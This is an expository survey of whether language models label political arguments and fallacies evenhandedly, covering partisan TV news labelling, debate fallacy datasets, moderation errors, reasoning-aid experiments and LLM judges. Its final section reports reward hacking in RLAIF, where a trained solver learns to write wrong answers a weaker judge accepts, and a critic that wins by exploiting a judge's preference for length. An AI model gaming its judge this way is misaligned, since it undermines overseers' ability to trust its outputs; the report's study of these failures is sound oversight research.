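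It is hard to hide which side an essay on abortion supports. Researchers could instead collect pairs of answers that raters from both parties consider equally good, then plant faults in the left-wing answer in half of the pairs and in the right-wing answer in the rest. A fair grader would catch faults equally often on both sides.

### From written answers to fallacy labels

None of these audits has a model identify fallacies in finished arguments from both sides, so none can estimate a false-positive rate for either side. A model might write equally strong essays for and against a higher minimum wage and still wrongly flag 10% of good arguments on one side and 20% on the other. Nobody has measured whether models that write more evenhandedly also judge arguments more evenhandedly.

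The audits reveal a kind of unevenness that a fallacy test could easily miss. In 22% of the contested pairs in *Poli-Bias*, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario's premise for one country but not for the other. If a labeller similarly declined to judge 22 of 100 fallacious arguments from side B but none of 100 from side A, and flagged 80% of those it did judge, it would catch 80 of A's fallacies and only about 62 of B's. Researchers who dropped the missing verdicts would report a detection rate of 80% for both sides.

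## Models labelling real political speech

Researchers run automatic labellers over large collections of political speech and compare the results for each side. If a labeller makes more mistakes on one side, the comparison can be wrong no matter how much speech it covers. Nobody appears to have published a count of fallacies by American party along with the labeller's error rates for each party. The largest recent study counts partisan rhetoric instead, and its checks against human judgment also show uneven errors.

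### Partisan rhetoric on television news

Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, analysed 408,464 news episodes that six American stations broadcast between January 2013 and March 2025. They cut the transcripts into 3.5 million segments of about 800 words, or roughly five minutes of airtime. Labelling every segment with GPT-4o would have cost too much, so they used it to label 10,000 episodes and trained small neural networks on those labels to label the rest.

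GPT-4o scored each segment from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative) and marked which of eight features it contained. Three features applied to each party separately: criticism of its views, support for its views, and blame directed at its politicians or policies. The other two were inflammatory language and a focus on facts. The table gives the share of segments with some of these features. Fox News's own side is the Republicans, and MSNBC and CNN's is the Democrats.

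| | Fox News | MSNBC | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports its own side's views | 69.8% | 39.3% | 22.7% |
| Criticises the other side's views | 61.6% | 52.5% | 35.0% |
| Inflammatory or derogatory language | 33.6% | 18.1% | 10.5% |
| Focus on facts | 16.6% | 32.9% | 49.4% |

Fox supported its own side more often than it criticised the other, while MSNBC and CNN did the reverse. ABC, CBS and NBC stayed close to neutral. The averages partly reflect who was in power. MSNBC and CNN criticised Republicans most during Donald Trump's first term, and Democratic presidents held office for about eight of the twelve years.

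Criticism and support are not fallacies, since either can rest on good arguments. Inflammatory language is closer to being one, since some lists of fallacies include it, but an argument that uses it can still be good. The small networks were also worst at imitating GPT-4o's labels for inflammatory language. GPT-4o had applied that label to only 53% of the test segments that they marked as inflammatory.

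### Uneven errors in the television labels

Three trained research assistants labelled 250 segments, which Dutta and colleagues chose to cover the full range of partisan scores and topics. GPT-4o's partisan scores correlated at 0.92 with the assistants' average. On the eight features, GPT-4o agreed with the assistants about as well as they agreed with each other, but its errors differed between the parties. The last column below shows GPT-4o's count as a percentage of the assistants' count, which is the detection rate divided by the share of correct labels.

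| Feature | Detection rate | Share of labels that were correct | GPT-4o's count relative to the assistants' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism of Democratic views | 74.7% | 88.6% | 84% |
| Criticism of Republican views | 61.1% | 83.3% | 73% |
| Support for Republican views | 78.7% | 88.6% | 89% |
| Support for Democratic views | 61.8% | 84.6% | 73% |
| Blame on Democrats | 82.1% | 88.9% | 92% |
| Blame on Republicans | 76.1% | 79.4% | 96% |

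In all three pairs, GPT-4o missed more of the rhetoric that favours Democrats. If it undercounted by the same proportions across the whole collection, the true share of Fox segments criticising Democrats would be about 73%, and the share of MSNBC segments criticising Republicans about 72%. The published nine-point gap would almost disappear. The gap in support for each station's own side would shrink less, from about 31 points to 25. MSNBC would still criticise more than it supports, because GPT-4o undercounted both features by the same proportion.

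This calculation is rough. The small networks added errors, and the shortfalls may differ between stations, but Dutta and colleagues don't report error rates for each station. The sample is also small. If about 90 of the 250 segments contained each kind of rhetoric, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 13 points between two detection rates. The observed differences are 14 points for criticism and 17 points for support.

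The published margins of error do not include any of this. The 95% interval for Fox's support of Republican views runs from 69.7% to 69.9%. It is narrow because the study has about 800,000 Fox segments, but a larger sample would not correct for a labeller that misses one side's rhetoric more often.

Dutta and colleagues checked whether their findings depended on GPT-4o's politics. They relabelled the 10,000 episodes with models from xAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and the main differences between stations remained. A lean peculiar to GPT-4o is therefore unlikely to explain those differences. However, all five models could still share errors, and Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their human assistants might have a liberal lean too.

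### Fallacies in presidential debates

A collection of US presidential debates with fallacies marked by hand comes closer to the question. In *Fallacious Argument Classification in Political Debates* (Goffredo, Haddadan and colleagues, 2022), three annotators marked 1,628 fallacies of six types in 31 debates from 1960 to 2016. The annotators could not see which candidate was speaking, though they could sometimes guess. One of the passages they marked is "Make America great again!" After labelling a shared sample to measure agreement, each annotator worked alone on a third of the remaining material, so a single person decided most of the labels.

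Goffredo, Chaves Espinoza and colleagues (2023), in *Argument-based Detection and Classification of Fallacies in Political Debates*, added the 2020 debates between Trump and Joe Biden. Their annotators found 232 fallacies there, including 147 appeals to emotion and 62 personal attacks. The enlarged collection is the basis of DISPUTool, a public website for analysing political debates. The version that Goffredo, Dore and colleagues (2025), in *DISPUTool 3.0*, describe covers 44 debates:

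| Type of fallacy | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to emotion | 1,591 | 58% |
| Appeal to authority | 433 | 16% |
| Personal attack | 341 | 12% |
| False cause | 179 | 7% |
| Slippery slope | 122 | 4% |
| Slogan | 78 | 3% |

Visitors to the site can filter the fallacies by candidate and compare opponents' totals. None of the three papers gives totals by party. Anyone could add up the candidates' figures by party, but a candidate who talks more has more chances to commit a fallacy. The annotators also marked 29,624 claims and 26,055 premises, so a researcher could at least calculate fallacies per claim.

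A bigger problem is that a party's total would reflect strong wording at least as much as faulty reasoning. In the 2022 version, 676 of the 1,628 fallacies were loaded language, meaning emotionally charged wording. In one example, a candidate calls an action by the Environmental Protection Agency "ridiculous". Whether that is fair depends on what the agency did and what reasons the candidate gave.

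DISPUTool can also find fallacies in text that a visitor supplies. Its detector has an F1 score of 0.74, but Goffredo and colleagues tested it only on sentences containing known fallacies and the sentences next to them. About 37% of the words in this test were part of a fallacy. The published results imply that the detector flagged roughly 82% of those words and 5% of the others. Fallacies make up a much smaller share of whole debates. If that share were 3% and the error rates stayed the same, about two thirds of the flagged words would not be part of a fallacy. The results do not show whether the errors fall equally on Democrats and Republicans.

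When the site flags a passage, it offers a "repaired" version written by one of Meta's Llama models, so a false flag can lead it to rewrite a good argument. Some of the training examples for these repairs are also doubtful. In one, a candidate says that the people can now compare his experience with his opponent's, and that both men will abide by the people's decision. The repair deletes this as an appeal to popular opinion, although the candidate is not citing anyone's opinion as evidence.

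### False positives when the speaker has a party

Evidence of unequal errors between parties has to come from other tasks. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied content moderation, where a model decides whether a comment is toxic. They took 5,000 online comments that human annotators had not considered toxic and added a short introduction to each, such as "In a discussion about politics, a Democrat commented:". The party label is a source cue. Any comment the model calls toxic counts as a false positive.

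| Model | "Someone" | "A Democrat" | "A Republican" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60% | 0.60% | 0.76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.98% | 1.36% | 2.14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.56% | 5.74% | 6.62% |

All three models wrongly flagged more comments when the speaker was a Republican than when the speaker was a Democrat, but the gap was always less than one percentage point. For GPT-4 Turbo, it was eight comments out of 5,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap was larger in relative terms, with over 50% more false positives for Republicans than for Democrats. Every model also produced more false positives when the speaker was introduced only as "a politician", so part of the effect comes from identifying the speaker as a politician, regardless of party.

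These models are old, and they judged toxicity rather than fallacies. Each comment was also the same under every introduction, so the results can't show whether models make more mistakes on one party's words and arguments than on the other's. Differences in what Republicans and Democrats say may be the larger source of unequal errors.

### Predicting votes in the European Parliament

A study of real speeches does include such differences. In *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) gave five models speeches from the European Parliament and asked whether each speaker would vote for or against the proposal under debate. Half of the votes in the test set were for and half against. The table lists the political groups from left to right and shows how often each model was correct when it was not given the speaker's group.

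| Political group | Llama-3.2-3B | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Mistral Large | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left (far left) | 47% | 66% | 70% | 68% | 75% |
| Greens | 61% | 62% | 65% | 65% | 66% |
| Socialists and Democrats | 89% | 74% | 80% | 76% | 88% |
| Renew (liberal) | 86% | 86% | 83% | 81% | 88% |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 81% | 78% | 79% | 80% | 83% |
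| European Conservatives and Reformists | 54% | 76% | 79% | 76% | 84% |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 60% | 72% | 79% | 80% | 86% |

Four of the five models were least accurate on the Greens and the Left. Only Llama-3.2-3B did badly on the right-wing groups, and it was still least accurate on the far left. *ParlAI Vote* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which describes a website built on the same data, states that accuracy drops most for the two groups furthest to the right, but the figures don't support this.

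The models' explanations suggest some causes of their errors. Lin and colleagues found that models often guessed from keywords, predicting a vote against when a speech mentioned "national sovereignty" and a vote for when it mentioned "climate". They also misread harsh criticism as a wish to improve a proposal, and tended to answer "for" when uncertain. Answering "for" by default causes more mistakes about groups that often vote against, so it could produce unequal accuracy without any political preference. GPT-4o also missed sarcasm, interpreting a remark that the Commission never makes mistakes as support.

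A labeller that misunderstands which conclusion a speaker is defending cannot reliably judge whether the reasons support it. Similar mistakes could therefore make fallacy labels uneven, though the vote study did not test this. It is hard to guess which side they would disadvantage. Lerner and Yvon found that models had the most difficulty predicting the wording of nationalist and radical-right manifestos, but all five models in the vote study predicted the far right's votes better than the far left's.

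Telling the models the speaker's political group usually improved their accuracy. Gemini's rose from 76% to 87% for the Conservatives and Reformists and from 65% to 72% for the Greens. Party names might also help a fallacy labeller interpret a speech, but they could bias its verdict.

### How unequal errors create a false gap

Even modest differences in error rates between parties can make one party seem to argue worse. The share of a party's arguments that get flagged depends on the labeller's detection rate, its false-positive rate and the share of arguments that really are fallacious.

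share flagged = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Suppose that 20% of the arguments on each side are fallacious and the labeller detects 80% of them. It wrongly flags 10% of side A's good arguments and 15% of side B's. In total, it flags 24% of A's arguments (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) and 28% of B's (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.15).

A researcher who knows the error rates can solve the same equation for prevalence:

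prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

This works only with each side's own rates. If the researcher instead measures one false-positive rate for both sides, using a validation set with equal numbers of good arguments from each, that rate will be 12.5%.

| | Side A | Side B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Share flagged | 24% | 28% | 4 points |
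| Corrected with each side's own rates | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Corrected with the pooled rate | 17.0% | 23.0% | 5.9 points |

The pooled correction widens the false gap, so the researcher would have been closer to the truth with the raw counts. The correction subtracts 12.5 points from both sides, which leaves the gap at 4 points, and then divides by 0.675 (0.8 − 0.125), which widens it to 5.9 points.

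Unequal errors can also hide a real difference. With the same error rates as before, if only 14% of B's arguments were fallacious, the labeller would flag about 24% of them, the same share as for A, even though B argues better.

### What a validation set must contain

Claiming that one party argues more fallaciously requires a hand-labelled sample of both parties' arguments, large enough to measure the model's error rates on each party separately. Most of the sample should be good arguments, because errors in the estimated false-positive rates distort the comparison most. The sample should also come from the same kind of speech as the full collection, since error rates measured on debates, for example, may not apply to television news.

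The researcher should choose the arguments at random, or at least record how likely each one was to be chosen, as Dutta and colleagues did with their 250 segments. A random sample will include good arguments that resemble fallacies, such as sound appeals to experts, about as often as each party uses them. This matters because some detectors flag argument schemes even when a speaker uses them well. Adding extra examples of such arguments helps measure the problem, but the researcher must then give them less weight when estimating the overall false-positive rate.

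The sample also has to be large. In the example above, 250 random arguments per side would contain about 200 good ones and 50 fallacious ones. Even if the researcher knew the flagged shares exactly, the corrected gap between the sides would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. With 1,250 arguments per side, the margin would still be about 4 points.

Comparing only the annotators' counts would give smaller margins, of about 7 and 3 points. Statistical methods that combine hand labels with a model's labels can do somewhat better than either approach. Dutta and colleagues used one to check how rhetoric relates to partisan scores, but did not apply it to the stations' percentages. A model that labels millions of arguments may therefore add little to a good hand-labelled sample for comparing parties.

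Finally, the annotators should include supporters of both parties, who label the same arguments independently and without the speakers' names. The researcher can then estimate the gap separately from each group's labels. If both sets of labels show that the same party argues more fallaciously, the finding doesn't depend on the annotators' party. If only one set does, the researcher has found a partisan disagreement about what counts as a fallacy.

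## Language models as neutral reasoning aids

A reader who asks a model about one newspaper column wants to judge that column better, unlike a researcher who labels thousands of speeches to get an accurate total. The effect of a fallacy label therefore also depends on whether the reader learns from it, defers to it or dismisses it as biased. Researchers have studied these reactions with fallacy lessons, emotional wording and politically slanted chatbots, but none of the experiments below gave people fallacy labels with a known political slant.

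### Teaching people to find fallacies

A model can act as a tutor and help people find a flaw themselves. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe LFTutor, which they built to teach by asking Socratic questions. The learner defends a fallacious text, and the tutor challenges the defence. For example, if a learner thinks a candidate is unfit for office because of a friend's scandals, the tutor might ask when the friend's actions harmed the candidate's work.

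For each reply from the learner, LFTutor:

1. checks whether the learner is raising a new point or repeating an old one;
2. works out what the reply lacks;
3. explains the flaw, asks for evidence, questions the assumption that links the evidence to the claim, or refutes a complete argument;
4. has another model check that its answer follows the chosen approach.

Twenty people debated two passages from US presidential debates with LFTutor and with a model given only a simple instruction to teach. They rated each tutor from 1 to 5 on nine measures, and LFTutor scored significantly higher on eight. It averaged 4.15 for helpfulness, compared with 3.35 for the simpler tutor. The ratings measure opinions of the tutors, not whether anyone became better at finding fallacies in new arguments.

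LFTutor also maintained its position far more often than the simpler tutor. In 1,000 simulated lessons with each, it did so in 88%, compared with 9% for the simpler one. This helps only if the text is fallacious. The passages came from the debate collection by Goffredo and colleagues, in which a single annotator decided most of the labels. A learner who rightly defends a mislabelled argument would face a tutor designed to maintain its position. Shi and colleagues did not test whether the tutor treats learners defending Democrats differently from those defending Republicans.

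There is better evidence that questions help people reason. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) found, in an experiment with 210 participants, that people judged logically flawed statements more accurately when an AI system phrased its explanations as questions than when it explained the flaw.

People may come to depend on a tool that gives them the answer, and may judge no better without it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, had 67 people judge whether news items were real over a month. Talking to a persuasive chatbot raised their accuracy by an average of 21%, but their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start. Each unaided test had only four new items per person, and the task was spotting fake news rather than bad reasoning.

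### Emotional wording

Readers of political arguments also have to see past emotional language. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) took 200 short fallacious arguments from the LOGIC dataset and had four language models make them more emotional, producing 800 new versions. The models added a vivid image, a personal story or loaded words. For example, an argument that people who don't like K-pop are racist became one about people who "hate" it.

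Three people labelled each argument with one of five fallacies or "none". Their F1 score for naming the fallacy fell from 0.56 on the originals to an average of 0.48 on the emotional versions, a relative drop of about 14.5%. They scored lowest, 0.38, on arguments to which Qwen3-32B had added loaded words. The share of arguments they considered fallacious fell from about 91% to 86%. Yet people found the emotional versions hardly more convincing than the originals.

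People who felt fear or sadness did worse (0.28 and 0.34) than those who felt enjoyment (0.53). But Chen and colleagues did not control which emotion each person felt, so the arguments that frighten people may be harder.

Some of the overall drop may have occurred because the rewriting removed the original fallacy from some arguments. In an earlier check of all the models and methods Chen and colleagues considered, the rewriting preserved the original reasoning in only 89% of cases. They then kept the methods that preserved it best, but even these may not have preserved it every time. The experiment also included no good arguments, so it can't show whether emotional wording makes people better or worse at recognising them.

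A model could help by restating a political argument in plain words before the reader judges it. This is a reasonable inference from the experiment, which tested only adding emotion, not removing it. The model would have to treat both sides' language alike, since toning down only one side's would give that side an advantage.

### Perceived slant and trust

Many Americans see a political slant in what language models write. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a survey by Stanford's Andrew Hall and two colleagues, in which more than 10,000 people rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The perceived slant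 was four times as large for OpenAI's models as for Google's.

When the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and trusted them more. But perceived neutrality is a poor guide to accuracy, and Hall warns that an answer can be correct without seeming neutral. Similarly, a model that labels fallacies could gain trust by finding one on each side, whether or not one was there. Consistency training can reduce actual slant, but it doesn't guarantee correct labels either.

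An accusation of bias can make a model less persuasive even if its answers stay the same. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans each talked with ChatGPT about an economic claim that they believed but mainstream economists reject, such as the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party. A stronger version also described the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed a photo of him with a politician from that party.

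Without a warning, belief in the claim fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the milder warning and by 0.86, or 28% less, after the stronger one. Without a warning, 34% of people completely abandoned the claim, compared with 22% after the stronger warning. People who read the stronger warning also wrote and argued more, so they were resisting the model rather than ignoring it. A general notice that AI systems can be biased had no significant effect.

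### Fact-checking bots with a political side

An openly partisan model can still change people's minds. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), He, Horne and Nevo built two fact-checking bots from GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets, such as MSNBC, and had instructions to reflect a left-wing view. The other searched right-leaning outlets, such as Fox News, and reflected a right-wing view. Users saw examples of each bot's outlets and colour-coded citations, and most recognised its lean.

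In the first study, 412 people used both bots, one after the other. In the second, 293 people chose one. Participants rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale before and after talking to a bot. The table shows the average change.

| Bot's verdict | True headlines, study 1 | True headlines, study 2 | False headlines, study 1 | False headlines, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
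| "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Whether the bot shared the user's politics made little difference. The main exception, in the first study, involved true headlines politically distant from the user. A bot's confirmation raised trust in these headlines less if the user saw the bot as far from their own views than if they saw it as moderately distant.

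The bots were right about 80–91% of the time, perhaps partly because both had instructions to consult fact-checking sites where possible. But wrong verdicts also changed people's trust in headlines. Calling a true headline false lowered trust in it about as much as calling it true raised trust.

### The case for an imperfect labeller

Experiments by Gampa and colleagues and by Ditto and colleagues showed that people are also partisan judges of arguments, so a labeller with some slant might still improve on a reader's own judgment. The fact-checking results support this if the labeller is accurate enough. With the first study's figures for true headlines, a bot that answers only "true" or "false" does more good than harm on average if it is right at least 51% of the time, since the benefit from its right answers (0.51 × 0.93) is then about equal to the harm from its wrong ones (0.49 × 0.96).

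If people reacted to fallacy labels as they did to the bots' verdicts, some fallacy labellers would fail that test. Llama-3.3-70B, which had a 74% false-positive rate on Singh's simple question, would lower people's trust in good arguments by about half a point on average. Claude Sonnet 5, which had a 38% rate on scheme-matched arguments, would raise it slightly.

A labeller can also help every individual reader and still tilt the wider debate. In this invented example, half of the readers support side A and half support side B:

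| | A's good arguments wrongly rejected | B's good arguments wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A's supporters, unaided | 10% | 40% |
| B's supporters, unaided | 40% | 10% |
| All readers, unaided | 25% | 25% |
| All readers, following the labeller | 15% | 25% |

If each side produces equally many good arguments, the labeller reduces every reader's error rate from 25% to 20% and makes both groups less partisan. But the unaided readers' biases cancelled out across the population, and the labeller's bias does not, so readers now judge A's good arguments more favourably than B's. A slant that is tolerable in one adviser among many therefore matters more when millions of people consult the same adviser.

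### Hidden and open slants

A slanted labeller that looks neutral might do more harm than an openly partisan one, because users have no reason to discount it. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this. In the study, 299 Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics and a city budget with GPT-3.5, without being told that some versions had a liberal or conservative slant. Only 54% of those who used a slanted version noticed. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points, while Republicans who used the liberal version raised it by an average of 5.0.

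The 28% drop in persuasion after the stronger warning about ChatGPT also suggests that openness gives users some protection. However, the model in that experiment was correcting a mistaken belief, so people who resisted it were rejecting good advice. If a warning makes users reject good and bad advice alike, it protects them only when most of the advice is bad.

Other results suggest that openness protects people less than one might hope. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that people who noticed the slant were less affected by it, although the sample was small and people who notice a slant may differ in other ways from those who don't. In a study by He and colleagues, the bots showed their political sources, but their wrong verdicts still changed people's trust.

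Open partisanship also lets people choose a model that agrees with them. When He and colleagues offered a choice, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning bot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall suggests that competing models with different politics could become either a healthy market of informed views or a media system controlled by billionaires. If fallacy labellers were openly partisan, each side might use one that mostly finds fallacies in the other side's arguments.

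A hidden slant is probably worse than a disclosed one for people who would be on their guard if they knew about it, but the evidence doesn't show that it is worse overall. To settle this, a study would need to show people the same slanted labels, some correct and some incorrect, with and without a disclosure. Until then, it seems safer to give users reasons they can check than to rely on a notice about bias.

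### A safer procedure, step by step

Suppose a reader wants to check this invented passage from a column:

> Governor Hale, a Democrat, wants to raise the state minimum wage from $14 to $17. The increase won't cause job losses. Maria Ortiz, a labour economist who studied the state's last three increases, found none after any of them. Only heartless Republicans still pretend otherwise.

Removing names and parties turns "Governor Hale, a Democrat" into "a governor", "Maria Ortiz" into "a labour economist", and "Republicans" into "opponents". The economist's profession stays because it is part of the argument. The insult also stays because deleting it would hide a possible fallacy.

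Researchers have tested hiding the source only indirectly. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, authorship labels affected people's ratings much more than the models', so hiding the source may help the reader more than the model. However, a model may misinterpret a real speech if the prompt omits the speaker's party.

The passage contains an argument from expert opinion and a personal attack. The reader should ask the model to identify the argument schemes before asking for a verdict, because models can mistake a scheme for a fallacy.

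*Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) offers some support for separating the two requests. While building a tool that checks essays, the researchers found that a model did worse when one prompt asked it both to map an argument and to judge it. The tool maps claims and reasons rather than Walton's schemes, and they tested it on only seven users.

**Asking the critical questions.** Ortiz is an expert in the right field, and her claim rests on her own research. The argument is weaker on Walton's third question: what did she say that implies the conclusion? She studied earlier increases, but the column doesn't give their size or mention whether other economists agree with her. If each increase was about 50 cents, her findings are weak evidence about a rise of $3. The insult fails as an argument because heartless people can still be right about jobs.

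Danry and colleagues' results suggest that questions like these could help the reader, but their experiment did not use Walton's questions or compare political sides. For now, this step is a reasonable proposal.

To run a **swap test**, the reader goes back to the original passage, makes the governor a Republican and the opponents Democrats, and asks for a new verdict in a separate conversation. The verdict should be the same. If it changes, the reader should ask about each version several more times, since models' answers also vary by chance. If the difference persists, the label is unreliable.

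Reversing the economist's finding would be a less fair test, because a model could reasonably judge the two arguments differently. If small increases had cost jobs, a larger one probably would too, so the argument against the plan would be stronger than the original argument for it.

The studies described here do not test whether showing users the results of a swap test improves their judgment.

**Report the uncertainty.** A bare label might call the whole passage an "appeal to authority", which would be misleading. A more useful answer would be:

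> The economist's findings support the claim if the earlier increases were of similar size, but the column leaves out their size and whether other economists agree. The insult to Republicans is no reason to think the plan is safe for jobs. Swapping the parties did not change this assessment.

This step needs testing most, because people may not treat an uncertain verdict as neutral. In He and colleagues' first study, a verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points, two thirds as much as an incorrect verdict of "false" did. In the second study, "unverifiable" raised trust slightly. Saying exactly what is missing might work better than a one-word verdict, but He and colleagues did not compare the two.

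Users may also become less aware of their own uncertainty once a model answers. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment that used questions about visual details in films and a model that usually got them wrong. Access to the model's advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. A reader using a model to assess a column could guard against this by writing down her own view before seeing the model's.

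Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure. A trial could randomly assign Democrats and Republicans to receive the full procedure, a bare label or no help, and have them judge good and fallacious arguments from both sides. Repeating the test a month later without help would show whether they had learned to ask the questions themselves.

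## Language models as judges in AI oversight

When developers use one language model's verdicts to train another, a model that applies fallacy labels unevenly can influence what the new model learns to argue. The verdicts take effect automatically, whereas a reader who distrusts a fallacy label can ignore it. Developers rely on LLM judges partly because AI systems now produce more work, and harder work, than people can check. Researchers call the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors *scalable oversight*.

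### Three uses of an LLM judge

The first use of judge models is to supply the reward for each answer in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The main danger is reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this with competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each. The reward was the share of votes in favour. During training, rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell, because the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

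A judge can also get help from a critic, a model that looks for flaws in an answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on programming and logic problems, using five pairings of a strong model and a weaker judge. In three pairings, the critic made the judge's verdicts more accurate, mainly by reducing the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

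Elasky and colleagues consider it worse for a judge to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that bad reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Both errors matter for evenhandedness. If a judge rejects one side's good arguments more often than the other's, the model will probably learn to make fewer good arguments for that side.

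In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts this with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. The hope behind debate is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent can point out the flaws, but the judge must still tell real flaws from invented ones. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examines 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly.

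Kenton and colleagues also trained their solver against a critic, whose reward was 1 − *r* when the solver's was *r*. With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with the correct answers gave 77.3%. But in early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Many of the solutions it defeated must have been correct, so the judge was in effect making false flags. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain.

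Debate has helped human judges more reliably than LLM judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

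The judge's prior beliefs also affected its accuracy. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the researchers instructed it to hold a true belief about the general topic, and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when they instructed it to hold a false one. The debates therefore tended to strengthen the judge's initial belief, much as belief bias would. Other models differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief, for example, rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. An instruction to hold a belief is also an imperfect substitute for one acquired in training.

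*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetoric unrelated to correctness shifted the verdicts of human debate judges too.

### How well models judge arguments

In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) compared how 23 models and people rate debate speeches. They used 631 opening speeches on 76 controversial topics, some by expert human debaters and the rest by older computer systems. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech in support of its topic. The best models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

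However, the stronger models gave lower scores than people did, especially to computer-generated speeches. Qwen-72B and people both gave the human experts' speeches about 4 on average, but Qwen-72B gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. Five of the best model judges rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts, perhaps partly because GPT-4.1's speeches were more clearly organised.

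A single score for a whole speech mixes the strength of its arguments with its style. If a model judge marks down clumsy writing more than people do, it will be harsher on whichever side writes more clumsily, even when both sides reason equally well. Sternlicht and colleagues do not compare political sides, so their results can't show whether this happens. They also tested only opening speeches, whereas a debate judge has to decide whether a rebuttal answers the argument before it.

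*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents LoFa, a benchmark that tests whether models give up correct answers when shown fallacious arguments. It contains 1,952 factual questions and about 19,500 arguments for wrong answers, using ten types of fallacy. Before the main test, a model must answer the question correctly and must not accept the false claim when it comes without an argument. It then receives up to three rounds of fallacious argument. Its score is the share of cases in which it does not switch to the wrong answer.

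Average scores ranged from about 60% for Llama-3.1-8B to 89% for DeepSeek-V3. The table shows results for four of the ten fallacies, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Fallacy in the argument | Llama-3.1-405B | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | 29% | 80% | 87% |
| Straw man | 57% | 78% | 85% |
| Appeal to authority | 80% | 67% | 80% |
| Circular reasoning | 93% | 89% | 93% |

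GPT-4's figure for appeals to authority is the average of its four published results, which range from 39% to 79%. The study's summary gives 71%, which appears to repeat the result from only one set.

Larger Llama models resisted fallacies better than smaller ones but had similar weak points. A debater trained against one of these judges could learn to use the fallacies that work best on it, and replacing the judge with a larger model from the same family might not remove the weakness. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its scores by 7 to 13 points for most fallacies but lowered its score for appeals to authority by about 2 points.

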